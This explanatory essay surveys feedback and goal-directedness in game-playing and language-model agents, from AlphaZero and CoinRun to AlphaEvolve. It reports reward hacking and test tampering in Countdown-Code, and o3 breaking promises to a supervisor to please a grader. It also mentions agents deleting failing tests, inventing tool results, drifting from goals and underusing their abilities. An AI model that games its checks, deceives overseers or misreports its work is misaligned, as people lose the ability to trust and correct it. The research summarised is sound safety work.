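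In 97% of these cases, the network chose the wrong move even though its own value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which the network gives a probability of only 28.8% to an immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a more cautious move, apparently because it overweights defensive considerations involving one pawn. A tree search would correct such an error as soon as it tried the mating move, because the resulting position is a win under the rules.

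Planning can also develop without a teacher that searches. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model or search that learned Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent formed internal plans, and when the researchers altered these plans, its actions changed accordingly. During training, the agent began to plan at the same time as it began to benefit from extra thinking time.

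### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of chess to search. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model of the game and uses it to search. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move would change that list, and a third uses the list to produce a value and suggested moves. The search is nearly the same as AlphaZero's, but it moves through these lists instead of real positions.

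Training only requires the lists to lead to correct predictions, several steps ahead, of rewards, values and the moves that the search would prefer. The lists need not describe the board. The model may leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions, and the actual rules of chess need not be written anywhere in it. MuZero still receives the legal moves for the current position from the game itself.

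MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how far the search could rely on the learned model. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, a hundred times longer than those in its training. In 57 Atari video games, it stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the model was less accurate for these games. It still played them well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing the move the network initially rates highest.

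### A theorem about agents with many goals

Some of these programs have a model because someone built one in, and others seem to have developed part of one in training. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must have one. The theorem applies to an agent that accepts many goals, such as "reach this state, then that one" or "do either this or that". The depth of a goal is the largest number of steps it can require. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

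The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 80% of pushes. We give it the goal of either pressing the red button and then having the door open at most 60 times in the next 100 pushes, or pressing the blue button and then having it open more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue. If we replace 60 with 90, it presses red. A perfect robot switches at 80, so someone can work out how often the door opens just by watching which button the robot presses. Repeating this for every action and every state gives a complete model of how the environment responds.

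If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the estimate recovered in this way is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.06 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.03 for a depth of 401. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.02.

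The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and that the agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, although the partly random agents must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. The extended theorem also requires the agent to handle far fewer goals.

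Real agents are unlikely to meet the requirement for every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, whose "model" could be a constant, but it doesn't cover an agent with only one goal, such as a thermostat or AlphaZero. It also doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the next step, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Chess also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because captured pieces never return to the board and a game cannot go back to most of its earlier positions.

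Another limit is that the theorem shows only that someone could extract a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses a model to make them. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would "contain" a model in this sense, although looking up an entry involves no prediction or planning. The goals in the proof also test a narrow skill. Once the robot has pressed a button, it only has to keep returning to the door and pushing, so nearly all of the information comes from its judgement of which outcome is more likely.

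## A game-playing agent that learned the wrong goal

AlphaZero's reward measured exactly what its programmers wanted, and its matches followed the same rules as its training games. Not every agent has these advantages. Two well-known agents learned to play video games through feedback that worked as designed, but both ended up doing something nobody had intended. One had a reward that measured the wrong thing, while the other had a correct reward but learned a goal that matched it only in training.

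### The boat that never finished

Most people would take the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced, so they used it as the reward for a learning agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

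The agent became very good at scoring points, so the learning itself had worked. DeepMind (2020) blames the failure on shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards given on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they depend only on changes in some measure of the agent's state. Suppose that measure were the percentage of the course completed. A boat that moved from 40% to 50% would gain 10 points and lose them if it drifted back to 40%, so a full circle would earn nothing. In the actual game, every circle earned the points for three targets. Drive reduction avoids the problem in the same way, so an animal in Keramati and Gutkin's theory cannot gain by dehydrating itself before it drinks.

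The thermostat above a lamp failed in a similar way, leaving its room at 17 °C. Its loop controlled the reading, just as the boat's training controlled the score, so a better controller would only have held the wrong temperature more exactly. But the lamp added the same error whatever the thermostat did, while the boat's training tried many ways of playing and kept those that scored best. A search like this tends to find the cases where the score and the intended goal differ, even if they agree almost everywhere else.

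An agent may go round in circles because it plays badly rather than because circling earns a high score. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had language models steer a boat round a small grid without telling them the aim. One model shuttled between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, while another completed laps. The shuttling model averaged 12.7 on a hidden measure of proper racing, compared with 48.4 for the other. But its visible score was also lower, at 9.4 compared with 24.1, so it was playing badly by either standard. The paper's training experiments on smaller models are closer to OpenAI's case, because further reward training raised the visible score without improving the hidden one.

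### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified.

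In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right, whatever was on the screen, collected it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. The agent's success rate is therefore little evidence that it was looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.6 percentage points could come from the agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

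Moving the coin works like Powers's test for the controlled variable. If the agent were controlling its distance from the coin, moving the coin would change its path. The coin may still have slightly influenced the agents in the original experiment, because they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

The same experiment makes it hard to say which wrong goal the agent had learned. During training, one part of the agent (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates value. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, but all 114 times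 the actor got that far, it went straight through and kept going right. The reward was for the coin, the critic valued the wall, and the policy was to go right, all of which led to the same place in ordinary training levels.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the goal instead of the goal itself. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although they needed only half of the keys.

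### Two per cent of the levels

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably in the test. Randomising the coin's position in more levels helped further. The 2% gave only a weak training signal. An agent that missed 41% of randomly placed coins, but otherwise played perfectly, would lose only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. If the coin never moved, the agent would lose nothing, so no amount of training on those levels could penalise it for going to the wall instead of the coin.

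*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) states this as a theorem. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is at most 1, and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α in reward on average. If training stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no greater than ε, training can produce such an agent. The agent can then fail once levels that distinguish the two goals become common. This failure is possible but not guaranteed, so the theorem is consistent with the large improvement at 2%.

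They also analysed training in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the coin then meets more and more levels where ignoring it loses reward. Any agent within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within ε of the best average reward on every later mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the trainers can produce levels that expose the mistake and that the reward is correct in those levels. The second assumption would fail in CoastRunners, where regret measured in game points would have led the boat back to the lagoon. In experiments, agents trained with existing approximations to this method misgeneralised less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, but still did so in some cases.

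How much variety an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that CoinRun agents learned to pursue the coin anywhere in a level after training with coins only in the last 20% of it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in one corner of a maze, and the agents kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

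### Playing without a reward signal

During training, the reward changes the numbers in the agent's neural network, which stay fixed once training ends. The screen still gives the agent feedback on its movements, so it can correct a jump, but the reward was never part of the network's input. To detect its mistake, the agent would need to know the result and have a standard to judge it by. A language-model agent can receive messages about results while it works, but the CoinRun agent receives none, and its critic would not help because it assigns a high value to the wall.

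Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert program for its next action whenever its own choice was uncertain. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. The researchers then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's network represented the coin weakly or not at all. The coin was always in the same place in training, so the agent had never needed to distinguish the coin from its location.

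Giving an agent its rewards as an input would not necessarily stop it from learning the wrong goal. The companion web page to *Goal Misgeneralization* describes agents that had to visit several locations in the right order and trained alongside an expert that always did so. The agents learned to follow their partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the locations in the worst order, the agents still followed and did far worse than if they had moved at random, although they could observe the penalties. Following had always worked in training, so they had never had to learn to stop when penalised.

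An agent can sometimes detect that its goal is ambiguous, but it needs outside information to choose the right one. Armstrong and colleagues tested a method owned by their company, Aligned AI. Using 50 test levels without rewards, the method produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. An agent that pursued both collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels. The figure rose to 71.70% when a person provided one bit of information by indicating which of two pictures showed success.

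### Telling the two failures apart

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong reward from goal misgeneralisation by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent trained on a wrong reward behaves badly but scores well, while an agent that has misgeneralised scores badly.

| | Thermostat by the lamp | Boat | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the feedback measures | Temperature beside the lamp | Targets hit | Coins collected |
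| What the behaviour brings about | A reading of 20 °C | Many hits | Arrival at the right-hand end |
| Score when the result is wrong | Perfect | High | Low |
| Effect of more feedback in that situation | The room stays at 17 °C | Better circling | The agent learns to seek the coin |

The boat therefore needed a different reward, since more training with the old one would have made its behaviour worse, whereas the CoinRun agent needed the same reward in more kinds of level. In general, feedback improves what it measures, in the situations where it measures it. This also applies to habits that persist after their outcome has lost its value, because a rat gets no feedback on pressing for food it no longer wants until it presses again.

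### Whether reward becomes the goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argues that training does not usually produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Turner's reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. Turner therefore objects to the natural way of describing such cases, which is to say that the boat wanted points and that the CoinRun agent wanted reward but looked for it in the wrong place.

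Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens the routines that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns how the button works and could press it itself. Pressing it would make the robot press it more in future, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to care about that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

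Training that selects agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. This weakens the argument, which Turner also considers, that such training must produce agents that seek reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. CoinRun fits this well, since its agents learned to go right. But CoinRun is weak evidence about more capable systems, because a small network that plays one game probably has no concept of reward to pursue.

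In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano argued that capable systems are different. A system that understands the world well tends to earn more reward by choosing actions because it expects them to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. Christiano added that an agent would settle on completing the task only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. The boat's score shows how much a mismatch can matter. Steve Byrnes took a position in between, arguing that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Reward and task completion usually go together in the first examples an agent meets, so it may come to want either or both. If it comes to want to complete the task and is capable enough to control what it tries next, it may avoid experiences that would change this.

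Byrnes's version seems the most defensible because it makes the answer depend on the training. Turner later limited the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly. This excludes AlphaZero, which uses search to choose moves by their predicted result. The essay also left open what happens when reward training starts from a language model, which has already learned a great deal about reward from its training text.

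Variety in training may then have the opposite effect to the one it had in CoinRun. Working out what earns a high score helps in every game, while a rule such as "go right" helps in one. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Changing CoinRun's levels can move the coin away from the wall, but collecting the coin still earns the reward in every level.

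### Changing what a model believes about its scoring

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reward training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

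| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In separate tests of coding style, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little. The model from late in training passed a test similar to Adams and Dickinson's test of whether a rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed, with the grader's approval in place of the food.

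This is good evidence that reward training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it expects to score well, at least in the tasks tested, but it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model might also seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher discussing o3's reasoning rejects the view that o3 simply seeks reward and says "we can't tell what it is".

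### Score-gaming that spreads

Højmark and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model can exploit its scoring without thinking about reward at all. It may only have learned a narrow trick that used to work.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how such tricks start. The researchers gave language models arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. When they rewarded eight models for passing, without preparatory training on this task, six got better at the puzzles and two learned to tamper. They then took models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked answers from a stronger model. They had kept every answer that passed the check, including about 1.2% that passed by cheating. After the same reward training,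 several of the models cheated often, one on more than 96% of puzzles, although one of the larger models never started cheating. In CoinRun, by contrast, a similarly small share of the training levels had pushed agents towards the right goal.

Gaming in one kind of task can affect a model's behaviour in others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding scores raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward flattery. Training on flattery raised the rate of gaming in coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activity in the direction associated with gaming while it wrote short stories, and its writing became less honest. Pushing in the opposite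 direction made its writing more honest, but the effect was smaller. Feedback therefore also changes behaviour in situations it does not measure, and it cannot ensure that those changes are improvements.

Models that learn to cheat may be learning a general goal of scoring well. When Højmark and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to game its scores, its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Khalifa and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. The model that cheated on 96% of puzzles almost always tampered in the same way, which looks like a habit copied from its examples. But models trained on the puzzles also cheated in other programming tasks, where the researchers were looking for a different kind of cheating, which a single fixed habit would not explain.

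## A language-model agent working from feedback

A large language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is, given the text so far. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By itself the model can only produce text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how engineers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, which the paper calls the runtime.

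The runtime gives the model a prompt containing the user's task and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that edits files and one that runs programs. The model continues the text, usually with some reasoning followed by a tool request in a fixed format that the runtime can recognise. The runtime runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until a stopping rule ends it, for instance when the model answers without requesting another tool, or when the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

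As with the CoinRun agent, the numbers in the model's neural network stay fixed while it works. But the text it reads keeps growing, and the results in that text can change what it does next. It can use those results partly because it learned from text written by people who had dealt with error messages and failed attempts.

### Correcting a hotel bill

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges some guests for one extra night. The owner asks an agent to fix this and make sure the program passes its 42 automatic tests. The agent runs the tests, and one fails because the program counts three nights instead of two for a stay from 30 June to 2 July. The agent opens the code and finds that the program treats every month as having 31 days, so it calculates 31 + 2 − 30 = 3.

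The agent changes 31 to 30 and runs the tests again. The June stay now has the right length, but a stay from 30 July to 2 August comes out one night short. The agent then replaces the calculation with a calendar function that counts the actual days. All the tests pass, and the agent writes a short summary without requesting another tool, so the runtime stops.

| Version of the calculation | 30 June to 2 July | 30 July to 2 August | Tests passed |
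|---|---|---|---|
| Every month has 31 days | 3 nights | 3 nights | 41 |
| Every month has 30 days | 2 nights | 2 nights | 41 |
| Calendar function | 2 nights | 3 nights | 42 |

The first change did not increase the number of tests passed. The test report was more useful than that count because it gave the dates and both the expected and actual number of nights. From these, the agent could tell whether the program was counting too many nights or too few.

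The prompt contains the owner's request, and the tests define it more exactly for 42 stays. Neither covers everything the owner wants, which is the right bill for every guest. If the agent had used a table of month lengths with 28 days for February, it could have passed the same tests and stopped. A guest staying from 28 February to 2 March 2028, a leap year, would then have paid for two nights instead of three.

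The runtime closes the loop by adding the test results to the text. Without them, the agent might have stopped after its first change and left the July guests undercharged. The runtime can also lose the goal. Many runtimes replace old text with a summary once the text gets too long, and if the summary mentioned only the need to pass all the tests, the agent could meet that goal by deleting the one that failed. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on details such as the wording of the prompt, the format of its saved memory and the rules for stopping and retrying.

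### Who checks the work

Tests are only one way to evaluate the agent's progress. A second model could read the new code, the first model could review its own work, or the hotel could wait for complaints.

| Source of feedback | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A wrong count in any of the 42 stays | Any stay without a test |
| A second model | The missing leap day | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
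| The model's own review | A slip in writing the code | A misunderstanding it still has |
| Guests | Bills that are too high | Bills that are too low |

The guests' feedback would also come months late. The model's own review is the cheapest and quickest feedback, but for some time it often did more harm than good. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. They pointed out that some earlier successes at self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

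When most answers are already right, a reviewer has few mistakes to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. If a review corrected a third of GPT-4's wrong answers, accuracy would rise by 1.5 percentage points, but making 1.6% of the right answers wrong would cancel that gain.

Training can teach a model to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues rewarded a model for getting the right answer on its second attempt and for improving on the first. Before this training, revising lowered the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, revising raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model needed an outside signal during training, but could then improve new answers without one. Reasoning models, trained with similar rewards on a much larger scale, now routinely check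 and revise their own steps. The 2023 result therefore no longer holds for language models in general, although a model still cannot learn by reflection alone how many guests will arrive tomorrow or whether a file exists.

A model can also invent its feedback. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models in a simulated world of blocks often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. An agent that does this is acting open-loop, even though its text looks like a record of actions and results.

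### AlphaEvolve

The agent in the hotel example worked on one version of a program at a time. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs and uses an automatic evaluator to decide which are worth developing. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a function that scores any candidate (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

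The system takes a program from its collection, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes a specific change to the code. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program, and the system stores it with its score as a possible starting point for later proposals. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a faster model, supplies many proposals, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones. To save time, the evaluator can run easy tests first and use harder ones only on programs that do well. Another model can grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity.

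AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice over gives 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. Used repeatedly on matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, AlphaEvolve's method would need about a tenth fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

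A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had improved a program for managing electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which the program found workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. In two days, the system had also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, whereas similar work had previously taken people months.

AlphaEvolve is a selection process in Demski's sense, since a bad proposal wastes only computing time. Suppose one proposal in 200 is a real improvement. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 500 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success. This works only if the evaluator can distinguish successes from failures. If it also wrongly accepted 1% of the other proposals, the 500 attempts would yield about five false improvements and only two or three real ones. Making more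 proposals wouldn't help, because both numbers would grow in proportion.

The system's effective goal is also whatever the evaluator scores. The prompt may describe the user's problem, but a program that scores well will beat one that scores badly, even if only the second fits the description. Writing a good scoring function can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve moved towards valid solutions. In effect, they formed a slower feedback loop around the automatic one. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the method excludes tasks that need experiments by hand, because no program can score the results.

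FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of proposals from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it works better with stronger models. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain much more feedback than FunSearch's, which may be part of the reason, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Doing less than it could

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by defining a model's goal-directedness as

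(actual performance − baseline) / (achievable performance − baseline).

The baseline is the performance of an agent that acts at random. Achievable performance is an estimate of how well the model would do if it used all its relevant capabilities. If actual performance is 5, the baseline is 2 and achievable performance is 8, goal-directedness is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. A weaker model that also scored 5, but could not have done better, would have a goal-directedness of 1.

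Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If one block is 9 cm high and another 8.5 cm, a model that measures each once has a 34% chance of ranking them wrongly. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces that chance to 5%.

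To estimate achievable performance, the researchers asked each model only to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 tower-building attempts in which the height estimates had errors of that size and the builder always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In another task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In a third task, it had to build the towers step by step while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights. For these tasks, the researchers separately measured how well each model could generate arrangements, compare them and carry out a plan.

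Most models did worse than their capabilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfalls on the information-gathering and combined tasks were too small to be certain.

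When tested only on carrying out a given plan, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to devise the plan, so they received lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it still fell well short of what it could have achieved.

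A low score could also mean that a model didn't see how to combine the smaller tasks. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The length of the text did not explain the decline either. Competing goals are harder to rule out. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that took three measurements instead of 16 might be serving those goals well. The scores therefore measure how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Newer models may behave differently.

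### Looking for the goal inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with measurements of what a model represents internally. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through small mazes, each shown to it in full as text. The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference.

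In one version, the agent needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model associated keys with progress in games. The CoinRun researchers' agents had also collected keys they didn't need, but they had learned to do so from rewards in the same game. Here, an association from earlier training seems to have competed with the goal given in the prompt.

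To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. It was right about 70% of the time. The decoded maps blurred the positions of the agent and the goal, but even in mazes 15 squares wide the best guess was on average less than two squares off. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

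That percentage is hard to interpret, because several of the four possible moves can be equally good, and a wrong move may match a blurred map by chance. Overall, 82.5% of the agent's moves were right according to the decoded maps, compared with about 87% according to the real mazes, so the maps accounted for the agent's moves no better than the mazes did. The maps did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal.

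The model's internal numbers also changed as it reasoned. A decoder could use them to predict the next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The model seems to keep a rough picture of the maze while it works out what to do, and then mainly the move it has chosen. But the researchers could change its choice only by altering many layers of the network at once. This is weaker evidence than in the study of Leela's chess network, where altering the numbers for a single square in one layer often changed the move.

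### Drift and set points

A thermostat's setting stays fixed while the heating runs, but a language-model agent's assigned goal is usually a few sentences in a text that grows with every action, and the rest of that text may steer the agent towards something else. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing ones. All the models drifted to some extent, though the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional support from its runtime, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the text grew longer, the models became more likely to continue its patterns, and this tendency correlated with drift.

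Language models can also struggle with goals that have a set point. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks that involved keeping a quantity near a target, where too much was as bad as too little. The models often did this well for a while and then began to increase the quantity without limit. When they had several goals to balance, they sometimes pursued only one. Once these failures began, the models rarely recovered. Some runs succeeded to the end, so the models could understand the task, and their feedback still showed that they were overshooting. The problem therefore lay in how they used the feedback. A thermostat's response to an error is fixed by its wiring, so it cannot make this mistake.

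Such weaknesses are more serious in long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps when it corrects none of them. If feedback lets it notice and repair nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to 90%. AlphaEvolve can work for days partly because its goal is in the scoring function, which stays the same however many programs it tries. An agent can get some of the same protection if its runtime repeats the original request at intervals or keeps the tests in a file the agent cannot edit.

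### How artificial agents differ from natural ones

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who describes organisms as feedback control systems, suggests in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) that developers who want more human-like AI could learn from how agency evolved. On his account, the animals on the evolutionary line to humans organised their behaviour in increasingly complex ways, each different in kind from the one before. *The Evolution of Agency* distinguishes four types. The first vertebrates had goal-directed agency, the first mammals had intentional agency and the first apes had rational agency, while shared agency came with early humans.

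A language-model agent with tools and memory shares features with each of these. It pursues a goal and monitors the results, as the hotel example showed, and it can compare plans before acting. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* credits great apes with planning for future goals and monitoring their own uncertainty. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that its measurements were too uncertain but did not change what it did. An artificial agent may therefore be able to express uncertainty without being able to act on it.

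In shared agency, people pursue a joint goal and regulate one another's behaviour as well as their own. Language-model agents meet part of this description because they can divide up a task and check each other's work. To cooperate well, they would also need to work out what others know and want. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match humans on many tests of this ability, but that their success often depends on the test's format. They are also better at describing what someone believes than at using that knowledge when they act. Developers widely expect memory and tools to help, but the survey found little evidence on this so far, and that evidence was mixed.

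Language models also develop in the reverse order from the agents in Tomasello's account, where language came last and helped agents who already had goals to coordinate. The models begin with human language and only later learn to act. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* draws a similar contrast with brains, in which prediction developed as a means of controlling behaviour. Signals about the body's needs and the results of its movements also reach a brain's decision-making circuits continuously, whereas a language-model agent receives only what its runtime puts into the text. According to the paper, this difference is shrinking because developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of actions. The model can then take over decisions from the runtime, such as when to stop or how to recover from an error.

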